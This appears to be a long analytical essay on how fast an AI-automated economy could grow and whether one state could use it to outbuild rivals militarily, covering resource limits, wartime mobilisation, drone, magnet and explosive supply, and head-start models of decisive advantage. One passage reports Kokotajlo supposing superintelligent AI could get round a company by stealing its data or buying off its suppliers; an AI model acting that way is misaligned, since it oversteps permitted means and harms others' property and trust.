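Metals look like a smaller problem than many people expect. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and copper is the most worrying metal that industry uses in bulk. Ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from about 2 per cent in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would mine ore containing about 0.25 per cent and need roughly twice as much equipment for each tonne of copper. At ten times today's size, the ore would be near a natural limit of about 0.1 per cent, below which copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock and take vastly more energy to extract. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in many uses.

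Binder thinks poorer ores would barely change the doubling time over the first few doublings. His estimates come from appendices that he says are less polished than the main text and were written with heavy help from AI. They only cover growth up to ten times the size of today's economy, a point the economy would pass in a little over three years if it doubled every year.

Time as well as money could limit how fast mining expands. When a critic of Forethought's note objected that raw materials would become very expensive, one of its writers replied that the estimate already included the cost of mining, and that industry had found new supplies or substitutes in the past. The critic answered that a new mine normally takes over ten years to find and assess, then more than four years to plan and build. Robots could dig faster, and governments could speed up permits, but a country without known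 deposits ready to develop might still wait years for some metals. It could buy them abroad as long as other countries were willing to sell.

Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal and gas could last longer, but burning them would severely damage the climate. If the economy switched entirely to electricity from solar panels with batteries, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 years to about 1.5, even at the prices Binder expects in 2030. With nuclear power, it would be about 1.4 years.

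Those times leave out construction delays, and the allowance for costlier fuel in the main table is much smaller than the cost of a full switch to solar power. A fully electric economy would therefore probably take closer to two years to double. Binder's solar figure also includes only four hours of battery storage, and he has agreed with a reader that this is not enough.

Solar power would also limit growth, because panels have to produce the energy used to make more panels. In the same discussion of Forethought's note, another reader cited studies in which a panel takes between one and four years to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Even if all the energy from existing panels went into making new ones, the number of panels would take about eight months to double if each took one year to do this, and nearly three years if each took four. Better panels would ease this limit,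 as would wind turbines, which can produce the energy used to make them in about six months.

### Building delays and the first few years

A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have been used to make other things. This delay matters much more in an economy that doubles every year than in a slow-growing one. Binder finds that if buildings took an average of two years to come into use after the materials were ready, and equipment took six months, the doubling time at round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

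He expects shorter delays. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Materials also arrive gradually during construction, so on average they wait for only about half the building time. Robots working day and night might regularly build as fast as Tesla did in Shanghai, but chip plants and nuclear power stations would be much harder to speed up.

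The bigger delay comes at the start, because today's American economy doesn't make nearly enough machines, metals and buildings. All the doubling times so far describe an economy that has already shifted most of its effort into making them. To estimate how long that shift would take, Binder used a simpler model with 71 industries, in which a planner chooses the fastest path that doesn't cut anyone's present consumption.

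In this model, output of machinery and metals can double within months because those industries start so small. Electricity output takes much longer to double, partly because the power industry is already large. Binder uses energy output as his best single measure of the economy's size. If the country reinvests up to half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If the country reinvests less and builds more slowly, the first doubling could take almost seven years.

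The number of robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Even a small start would catch up quickly. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put 13 per cent of national output each year into a separate autonomous sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it still doubles after about twelve. Going from 13 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about seven halvings, and each halving delays the result by only about one doubling time of the autonomous sector.

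Binder assumes a planner who makes no mistakes, though, and who always knows which industry's output will run short next. Real governments and investors would build some of the wrong factories. Binder also counts from the point when robots can already do every job and the techniques for using them are mature. On the other hand, firms might have shifted towards automation before then, which would save time. Four or five years is a reasonable estimate for a country that was trying hard, but an ordinary investment boom would probably take longer.

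### Work that machines cannot do

Suppose robots could do nearly everything in industry except a few awkward jobs. Would those jobs stop growth?

Binder thinks tasks that still need people would only limit growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers who used to do the other nineteen could all move to that task. Output could then grow twentyfold before the country ran out of people. He expects that somebody would have automated the last task by then.

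Some economists are less optimistic, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the disagreement. Jones and Tonetti argue that even if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, the slowest tasks will hold growth back, because doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. For example, extra wheels on a car don't make up for missing brakes. Jones calls the slowest tasks "weak links". Davidson and colleagues answer that growth could still become explosive despite these bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

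The danger of conquest depends much less on this dispute than on how much of the work people still have to do. A twentyfold limit would still let output double more than four times. But if people had to do a third of the work, output could grow only threefold before factories needed more workers.

Binder's arithmetic also assumes that people can change jobs easily. A lawyer or a shop assistant cannot quickly learn to repair a chip plant, and the jobs that are hardest to automate may well be the ones that take people longest to learn. Wiring and fault-finding are already hard to automate in drone plants. If specialists had to do a twentieth of the work and the country had few of them, growth would stall long before industry reached twenty times its original size.

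### Slow adoption and regulation

New technology usually takes years to spread. Electric motors took decades to transform factories, because owners had to rebuild their plants to make good use of them. Binder accepts that something similar might delay an industrial explosion, but he expects AI workers to spread faster because adopting them would be more like hiring skilled employees than installing a new kind of equipment. This is convincing for office work, where AI needs only a computer, but less so for a steelworks, which would need robots and would probably have to stop production to install them.

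He also treats a delay of a few years as minor, because nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will happen at all, but a few years' difference between two rival countries could matter far more.

Governments could limit growth to protect jobs, forests or the climate. Binder thinks such limits would be hard to keep. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States gave them up, China could end up with a vastly larger industry. Military rivalry would make restraint even harder. But many countries have restricted nuclear power for decades despite its benefits, so governments don't always allow whatever is profitable, though they have never had to refuse something that could double their industry every year or two.

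People might also not want so many goods. Few households want eight times as many cars. But Binder estimates that raising everyone in the world to a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. And a state could always buy what households did not want, including weapons.

### Why economists forecast so much less

Most economists expect AI to add far less to growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts from both extremes. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise output by a little over 1 per cent in total over ten years. Aschenbrenner suggested growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade.

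Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) points out that economists also tend to rely on past data that treat AI as one more kind of information technology, which makes their estimates low. Such data cannot show what would happen if machines replaced all industrial workers, because that has never happened.

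The two sides also measure different things. Economists forecast gross domestic product, the market value of everything a country produces, including services such as haircuts and legal advice, while Binder counts only physical goods. If machines became very cheap, a country could make ten times as many while its gross domestic product rose much less. For military purposes, the number of machines matters more than their price.

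Some doubts remain even if full automation arrives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls it a "herculean task" to keep a leading economy growing at even 3 per cent a year, and argues that this should make much faster growth less believable. Much of that difficulty comes from having a fixed workforce and needing new ideas, and Binder's robot economy would escape both. But some of it comes from local opposition, slow courts and bad planning, which robots would not remove. The essay also claims that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times today's output. Even if that is right, output could double four times before reaching that limit.

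None of this shows how likely an industrial explosion is. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo reposted the interview on an online forum and commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. The criticism is fair. To estimate the likelihood, Binder would have to judge whether AI will learn to do nearly all physical work, whether robots will become cheap enough, and whether governments will let firms build them in large enough numbers. He accepts that full automation may never happen. He also thinks that present AI systems are not close to doing everything people can do, and says he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

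## How large a force could an automated economy build, and how soon?

If a state's industry could double every year, its government would get the largest machine force by spending the first several years building factories and almost no weapons. After five years, the force could be three times as large as one built at a steady pace. But factories need time to switch from civilian goods to weapons, and some weapon ingredients, especially explosives, come from plants that are rare in an ordinary economy.

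### Factories first, weapons later

Suppose an autonomous sector makes goods worth Y a year, and its output grows at rate g if it reinvests everything. The government wants as many weapons as possible within T years.

If the government has one unit of output to spend and three years to go, it can buy one unit of weapons. If it buys factories instead, they add g units to output in every remaining year. With g at 0.7, which roughly matches the yearly doubling of Binder's economy, those factories would make 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units of weapons by the deadline. With only one year to go, they would make 0.7 units, so buying weapons would be better. The two choices are equal when 1/g years remain, which here is about 1.4 years. The government would therefore get the most weapons by reinvesting everything until that point and making only weapons afterwards.

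Over five years, this means reinvesting for about 3.6 years, by which time output is 12 times as large, and then arming for 1.4 years. Total military output is (Y/g) × e^(gT − 1), or about 17 years' worth of the sector's starting output. The table compares this with two simpler plans, using the same unit.

| Output doubles every | Years to the deadline | Reinvest, then arm | Steady 20% to arms | Everything to arms |
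|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1 year | 5 | 17 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2 years | 5 | 6 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 years | 10 | 35 | 11 | 10 |

Delaying weapons production leads to a much larger force only if growth is fast or the deadline is distant. If output doubles every two years, a government that makes no weapons for the first two years has only a fifth more weapons after five years than one that starts immediately.

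The calculation also starts with an autonomous sector that already works and makes mostly machines. Today's economy would need four or five years to reach that point, even with robots that could do every job. A government starting from today's economy with such robots would probably need nine or ten years in all to build the force in the second row.

The model leaves out retooling and assumes that a factory can switch from lathes to missiles overnight. If every plant stood idle for eight months during the switch, the force would shrink from 17 years' worth of output to 11. If the switch took two years, the force would be about 4 years' worth, and a government that already had arms plants would have built a larger force by running them from the start.

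The model also assumes that the government knows when the war will begin. If a rival attacked in the third year, the state would have no new weapons to fight with. A government that feared an early attack would probably keep making some arms throughout and accept a smaller force. Another reason to build late is that an army that keeps changing its designs may have little use in the fifth year for drones made in the first. It would still need to make some early, because engineers learn from the first batches how to make later ones cheaper and more reliable.

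### How much warning rivals would get

A government following the best plan would build no new weapons for more than three and a half years, then build all of them in 17 months. Even a state that steadily devoted 20 per cent of its fast-growing output to weapons for five years would build almost three-fifths of its force in the last 17 months, because its factories would be much bigger by then.

Rivals who counted drones and missiles would therefore notice the danger when they had little time left to build their own. They would have to watch factories, power stations, machine tools and robots instead. But a government that wants its people to be rich would build the same things as one planning a war, and outsiders could not tell the two apart until the factories switched to weapons. Inspectors inside the plants might see the retooling begin, but that would give rivals only months of extra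 warning.

### Car and aircraft plants in the 1940s

The United States' conversion of much of its industry during the Second World War gives some idea of how long a switch to military production might take. American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output doubled about every nine months, faster than Binder's automated economy would grow. But the aircraft industry was tiny at first and, like the solar panel and smartphone industries later, could draw on a much larger economy.

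Production also started slowly. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor almost nineteen months later, none of the new plants authorised after June 1940 to build combat aircraft had produced one, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history. Production in the first year of the war came mainly from older plants, which British and French orders had helped to enlarge. A new assembly plant took 31 months on average to reach full output, including 18 months to produce its first acceptable aircraft. Some plants failed altogether, including one in New Orleans that cost more than $23 million and delivered two transport planes.

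The car industry had far more machines, but its owners didn't want to give up their best sales in years. They claimed that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and toolmakers put the figure at 50 per cent. The government settled the argument by stopping production of cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. By June, the industry was using about 66 per cent of its machine tools for war work. Car makers went on to build more than half of the country's aircraft engines.

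Manufacturers could switch a machine tool to war work much faster than they could bring a whole plant to full output. Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because toolmakers needed that time to make the special machinery. Changing a working aircraft plant to a different type of plane took 28 months on average, though the plant kept building the old type for much of that time. Total American munitions production peaked only in late 1943 and early 1944, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.

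Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows what could go wrong. Ford planned to build B-24 bombers the way it built cars, which required a fixed design, but the government kept changing the aircraft. Each change required slow, expensive work on the assembly line, and by 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run", according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford delivered its first bomber in September 1942, but four-fifths of the 6,791 complete aircraft counted in the official history came in 1944 and 1945. By April 1944, the plant was completing one bomber every 63 minutes. That autumn, as Ford planned to speed up further, the government cut its order because it wanted the more advanced B-29.

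Producing the wrong weapon quickly was a risk from the beginning. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build 500 fighters a day. The official history concludes that this would have produced far more fighters than the air forces needed and fewer bombers, and that freezing the designs of 1940 might have been disastrous. A government that ordered a billion copies of one drone could make the same mistake, and would have little time to correct it if it had put off building weapons until the last 17 months.

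AI would shorten some of these delays. Ford had to redraw the whole B-24 before mass-producing it, and AI might do the redrawing in days. Robots would not need to take classes in riveting, and those that could change tasks easily would need less special machinery. But someone would still have to make the dies, test stands and fixtures, and prove that the weapons worked.

Civilian factories already convert much faster when the new product resembles the old one. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that fully refitting an American assembly plant can take six to ten months. Their example is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for converting a factory from delivery drones to attack drones. Converting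 one from cars to guided missiles would probably take longer.

### Robot workers as a reserve army

A state with tens of millions of robot workers might try to skip some of this and send the workers to fight. RethinkX, which forecasts the effects of new technology, argues in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) that the workers would amount to a reserve army, because a software update could give a humanoid robot a new job in an afternoon. It also points out that armies are already arming robots much like those sold to civilians. The US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots with an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's army showed a rifle-carrying robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024.

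RethinkX also accepts that a worker robot would need weapons, hardening and secure communications before it could fight. Most of today's industrial robots are fixed arms that run on mains electricity, so they would be useless at a front. A humanoid could walk there, but its battery would last a few hours, mud and rain would get into joints designed for a clean floor, and its software would have been trained to find boxes rather than enemies who hide and shoot back. Jamming could cut it off from the remote computers that do some of its processing. And if a single update could turn a million workers into soldiers overnight, an enemy who broke into the update system could disable all of them just as quickly.

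Humanoids would also be expensive infantry. At Binder's price of $30,000, one robot would cost as much as 60 small attack drones at $500 each, and a robot walking at human speed is an easy target for a drone. Every robot sent to the front would be one fewer working in a factory when the government most needed production.

Robot workers would be much more useful behind the front. Most people in a modern army drive, cook, carry, repair or load, and a robot that moves crates in a warehouse could do the same at an ammunition depot with few changes. RethinkX is largely right that a government could quickly call up its robot workforce for these jobs, but it would still need purpose-built weapons to do the fighting.

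### How many robots and drones?

In Binder's model of the transition, with plants working round the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière started instead from the factories and parts that robot makers have now, and asked how many robots the world could make if demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027.

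| Type | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate clearly within reach by end of 2030 | Plausible yearly rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The figures for humanoids are yearly production, while Binder counts all the robots in existence. To compare them, suppose humanoid production reached half a million a year by the end of 2028, rose steadily to the plausible range by the end of 2030, and then doubled in 2031. After four years the world would have made between 10 and 20 million humanoids, or between 4 and 7 million with the lower range. Binder's 20 million is therefore at the top of what the parts makers could support, and he counts only the United States, while Denain and Rivière count the whole world.

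The precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, is the part most likely to run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and all the suitable ones now produced would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New plants could open fairly quickly because reducers, unlike chips, don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were high enough. They assume that people run the factories, and they don't account for robots building more robots. Their estimate is therefore a fair check on Binder's projection for the fourth year but of little use for the eighth, when robots would be doing most of the work.

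Human workers using existing methods could make 100 to 200 million drones a year worldwide, at least ten times as many as Ukraine expects to build in 2026. Many of these would be civilian drones, and they would be divided among countries. But a large industrial state that bought a tenth of them would get 10 to 20 million a year without any industrial explosion.

### Batteries, chips and magnets

Batteries would probably not limit such a force. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of battery capacity a year, according to Denain and Rivière. A small attack drone might need 0.15 kilowatt-hours, so 200 million drones would take 1.5 per cent of a year's output. Cameras are also plentiful, at 7 billion a year.

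Guidance chips are harder to judge. Denain and Rivière list chips as a possible limit on drone production. A cheap drone that recognises its own targets needs something like a phone's processor. Phone makers use more than a billion of those a year, so a government could get many by diverting them from phone makers. Missiles for hitting fast aircraft need specialised sensors and electronics that nobody makes in such quantities. Many countries also depend on chips from Taiwan, and a war could cut off that supply.

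Magnets matter more for robots. The strongest motors use magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Alden estimates in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that each humanoid needs 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets. Building ten million humanoids a year would use about 12 per cent of the present supply of the "heavy" rare earths that help magnets withstand heat, and about a tenth of the supply of the main "light" ones. Binder's economy would have to add roughly 100 million robots a year by its eighth year, which would use more than the world's present supply of both.

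That is a problem for a state without its own rare-earth mines and refineries, especially as China restricts exports of heavy rare earths. But engineers can work around it. Motors with ferrite magnets are about 30 per cent heavier for the same turning force, which is acceptable in a robot's hip but awkward in its fingers. Higher gearing allows smaller magnets but needs more precision reducers, whose supply worries Denain and Rivière. Alden thinks Western firms can get enough reducers, so the two analyses disagree about which part would run out first. Either shortage would slow the growth of the robot workforce before it limited the supply of small drones.

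### Explosives

Explosives are harder to get in bulk. Suppose an autonomous sector starts with an output of $100 billion a year. Seventeen years of that output would buy about 50 million attack drones at $35,000 each, the estimated price of a Shahed. If each drone carried 30 kilograms of explosive, the force would need 1.5 million tonnes. Russia makes a little over 50,000 tonnes of TNT a year, according to figures from the Swedish company Swebal in *Swedish, Polish firms invest in TNT plants to quench Europe's ammo thirst* (Defense News, 2026). At that rate, Russia would take about 30 years to fill the drones.

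European countries would take far longer. They had seven major TNT plants between them at the end of the Cold War and now have one, in Poland. Swebal is building another in Sweden, which should make more than 4,000 tonnes a year from 2028. Even if all of that went into drones, it would be enough for only about 130,000 a year, and Swebal expects makers of missiles and artillery shells to buy around 70 per cent. Swebal has a commercial reason to stress the shortage, but governments are acting as if the shortage were real. In November 2024 the US Army ordered a TNT plant in Kentucky, the first in the United States in decades. Breaking Defense's *Army inks $435 million deal for new TNT production facility* (2024) reported that the plant should be ready four years later.

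Two stronger explosives, RDX and HMX, are just as scarce. Nearly all American warheads and propellants rely on them, and a single plant in Holston, Tennessee, makes them for the whole country (Aris 2026, *US running out of explosives due to Tennessee plant bottleneck*). The Army wants to more than double RDX production by July 2028. Outside analysts doubt that it can, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, partly because two missile programmes are already competing for any extra output from Holston.

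Years of small orders explain these late dates as much as any difficulty with the chemistry does. In 1944 Holston ran ten production lines, against two today, and at its peak it shipped more than 450 tonnes of explosives a day. Nine plants at that rate could make the 1.5 million tonnes in a year. Aris attributes much of the present shortage to Western governments' refusal to sign the contracts that companies needed before expanding. A government preparing for conquest would sign them. Automation might help less here than in a drone factory, because a chemical plant needs few workers for its size, and most of the effort goes into special equipment and preventing accidents.

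Civilian industry could supply some of the rest. The German arms maker Rheinmetall is converting a civilian plant to make military-grade nitrocellulose, a propellant ingredient that is also short in Europe, according to the European Policy Centre's *Running on empty*. Mines also use large amounts of explosive, mostly based on ammonium nitrate, which is also a fertiliser, and very rapid industrial growth would require a great deal of mining. In both world wars, armies mixed ammonium nitrate with TNT to stretch their TNT supplies. A state could do that again if it accepted weaker warheads or heavier drones.

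Because these plants take so long to build, a government that planned to arm in the last 17 months would have to start on them well before the switch. That would warn its rivals earlier than the weapons themselves would, and more clearly than the growth of its ordinary factories. The government could pass off a lot of ammonium nitrate as supplies for mines and farms, but several new RDX plants would be much harder to explain.

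## Could one state get far enough ahead of the others?

A state that began automated growth a year or two before an equal rival could produce two to four times as much as that rival. That lead might be enough to threaten a neighbour, but not to outproduce the rest of the world combined. The state could get much further ahead only if its growth kept speeding up and it stopped other countries from copying its machines.

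### What a head start is worth

If two states' industries start at the same size and grow equally fast, the leader's output is 2^(L/D) times the follower's, where L is the leader's head start and D is the doubling time. The table shows this ratio.

| Head start | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
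| 1 year | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The leader gains this advantage before its rival begins. Once both are growing at the same rate, the ratio of their output stays fixed, so a leader that makes four times as much as its rival still does after both have grown a hundredfold. If both then reach the same limit, such as a shortage of energy, the follower gets there two years after the leader and catches up.

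States rarely start out equal. If industry doubles every year, a country with a third of its neighbour's industry would need a head start of 1.6 years to catch up, and 3.6 years to have four times as much.

A state with four times its rival's output also may not have four times the weapons. If the leader spent 20 per cent of its output on arms, the rival could match that amount by spending 80 per cent of its own. But the rival would then be building few new factories, and within a year the leader's output would be six times the rival's instead of four.

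### Why faster and faster growth would widen the gap

A lead of a given number of years means a larger gap in relative size as doubling times get shorter. Davidson uses this point in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow by 3 per cent a year. The larger one is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until both economies double every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

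Davidson expects growth to speed up because output could buy more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and better technology. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If k is 0.03 and two economies start at 1 and 1.5, they reach 2.5 and 15 after 20 years. Two years later, the smaller has reached almost 3 and the larger 150. The equation soon makes output infinite, so it can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

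Binder's estimates don't include this acceleration. His automated economy grows at a constant rate, so a head start would give it a fixed advantage.

The lead a state would need might also get shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the development of AI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a 30-year lead in technology would have let one state conquer the world several times since the industrial revolution. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

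In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compared the competitors to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If most of the push comes from a wind blowing on both cars, representing discoveries that everyone can use, the gap in time shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of very fast progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

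A lead in output is also different from a lead in technology. A state that had simply built more factories of the present kind would have more weapons than its rival, but they might not be any better. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, includes the claim that having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, which is roughly how long a rich economy now takes to double. But the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, and American technology is not 90 years ahead.

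### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

Trade makes it much harder for one state to get far ahead. If size speeds up growth, countries that trade with one another grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could pull away from the rest.

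Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly get far enough ahead of the others. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output rose eightfold compared with everyone else's, the American share would reach about 70 per cent. The same calculation gives China two thirds. But by Davidson's figures, Britain's share took four centuries to rise from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and it was still far below half. This is weak evidence that a country could go from a quarter to 70 per cent in a few years.

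An alliance could reach half of world output more easily than a single state. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent. If Canada alone left, the rest would fall below half.

No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for chips runs through many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If output doubled every year, a country would recover in about 19 months, so he thinks an ambitious government might accept the loss or, more likely, reduce its trade gradually. But his example assumes that every country loses equally. A country that depended on foreign magnets or chip-making machines could lose far more than its rivals.

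An alliance that outgrew everyone else might also split. In Davidson's example, 51 people out of 100 form a group and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never form the first group. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would have less trouble staying together because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

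He also considers a race for unowned resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could dwarf every other economy. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of those resources, which would make its lead permanent but no larger. All this would require far more than the robot factories that a war of conquest would need.

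### Copying and leaks

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart, or pay to use an AI model and train its own model on the answers.

The leading state's own companies would help its rivals catch up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by directing production abroad. A German carmaker might use American AI to build robots in Germany, where the government could tax or seize them. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales, and Chinese companies might win those customers instead. Davidson thinks a government would try this only if a small group had seized power, or if the United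 States and its allies wanted to shut out authoritarian states by extending their limits on chip exports.

Kokotajlo expects copying to matter less, because people would still spy and reverse-engineer at human speed. He pointed out in 2019 that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build an atomic bomb. He conceded that England failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home despite banning its export, but he thought an AI project would be easier to seal off than a whole economy.

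When Kokotajlo raised this point in an online discussion of Davidson's essay, Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so they could also copy faster. They came to agree that much depended on how good the followers' AI was. Davidson accepted that an AI six months behind might be hopelessly outclassed during a burst of rapid AI progress. But once progress slowed, followers could get equally good AI while the leader was still spending years building factories.

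If a robot industry doubled once a year, human engineers in a rival country could copy its factories fast enough to limit the leader's advantage. If they took a year to copy one, their country would fall behind by one doubling. The leader would also find it much harder to hide thousands of factories and their suppliers than to hide a computer program.

### Could a small country do it?

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo claimed that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it got far enough ahead in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was Israel with a six-month lead. He first supposed that the United States had more than ten times as much computing power as Israel, but withdrew that version because the United States would catch up quickly. He assumed instead that Israel already had superintelligence and the United States was six months away from it. Israel would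 sell software, drug designs and advice, then spend the money on minerals and new factories.

Davidson objected that anyone trying to grow this fast would need help from companies that know how to make difficult things. He imagined an AI company that wanted to use ASML's knowledge. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the AI company in second place. Kokotajlo answered that the AI company's superintelligent systems could get round this by buying ASML, stealing its data or paying its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep their most important knowledge on isolated computers and in people's heads.

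The two men mostly disagreed about how quickly factories could double. Israel's economy is about a fiftieth the size of America's. If output doubled every year, a six-month lead would raise that to about one thirty-fifth. If it doubled every month, the same lead would multiply Israel's output by 64 and make it slightly larger than America's. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something as fast as molecular machines within three months at 5 per cent or more, but below half. Nothing about known industrial methods suggests that factories could double so quickly, so the argument that a small country could rule the world depends on technology that nobody has.

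A small country would need a much smaller lead to threaten one neighbour. If it began with half its neighbour's industry and doubled that every year, a three-year head start would leave it with four times as much industry as its neighbour.

### When early leads last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models competition between a leader and a follower. It tracks the leader's advantages in AI quality, in how widely the economy uses AI, and in computing hardware. Imitation erodes these advantages. But better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

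In the core of the model, x is the lead in AI quality and z is the lead in its use. Each year, x changes by λₓx + βz and z changes by ρx + λ_z z. Suppose x and z are equal and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own, so both λs are −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, each lead shrinks by 10 per cent a year. If they are 0.3, each grows by 10 per cent. When both λs are negative, the leads grow if β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z and there is enough hardware. A lead can last even when rivals copy quickly, as long as using AI improves it quickly enough.

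Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The leader's advantage eventually faded in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the advantage was on course to keep growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

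These shares depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not probabilities. He drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. Any positive value represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up research on still better AI, so a lead in AI quality grows by itself. Five eighths of the range is positive, so five eighths of the runs would be expected to diverge for that reason alone. Runs with a positive value account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the remaining runs, about 1,500, produced such a gap.

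The length of the initial advantage mattered less. When investment responded quickly, extending it from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. Even with an intelligence explosion, such gaps took about ten years on average to appear. A government hoping to outgrow its rivals by that much might have to wait much longer than one that wanted to attack a single neighbour.

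Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader was five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, strong restrictions on the leader's computing and supply chains prevented it in 93 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The model leaves out alliances and war, and Sytsma stresses that a much richer state may still be unable to force others to obey. One obvious reason is that the other states may have nuclear weapons.

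### China's factories and America's AI

To build a machine force quickly, a state needs AI that can run factories, and enough factories, power stations and parts to put that AI to work. The United States leads in AI, while China has much more industrial capacity.

RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski, gives reasons to think China could get ahead. Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus, points out that Chinese companies sold almost 90 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. The two largest each sold more than 5,000, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as parts for a Chinese one. China also makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints.

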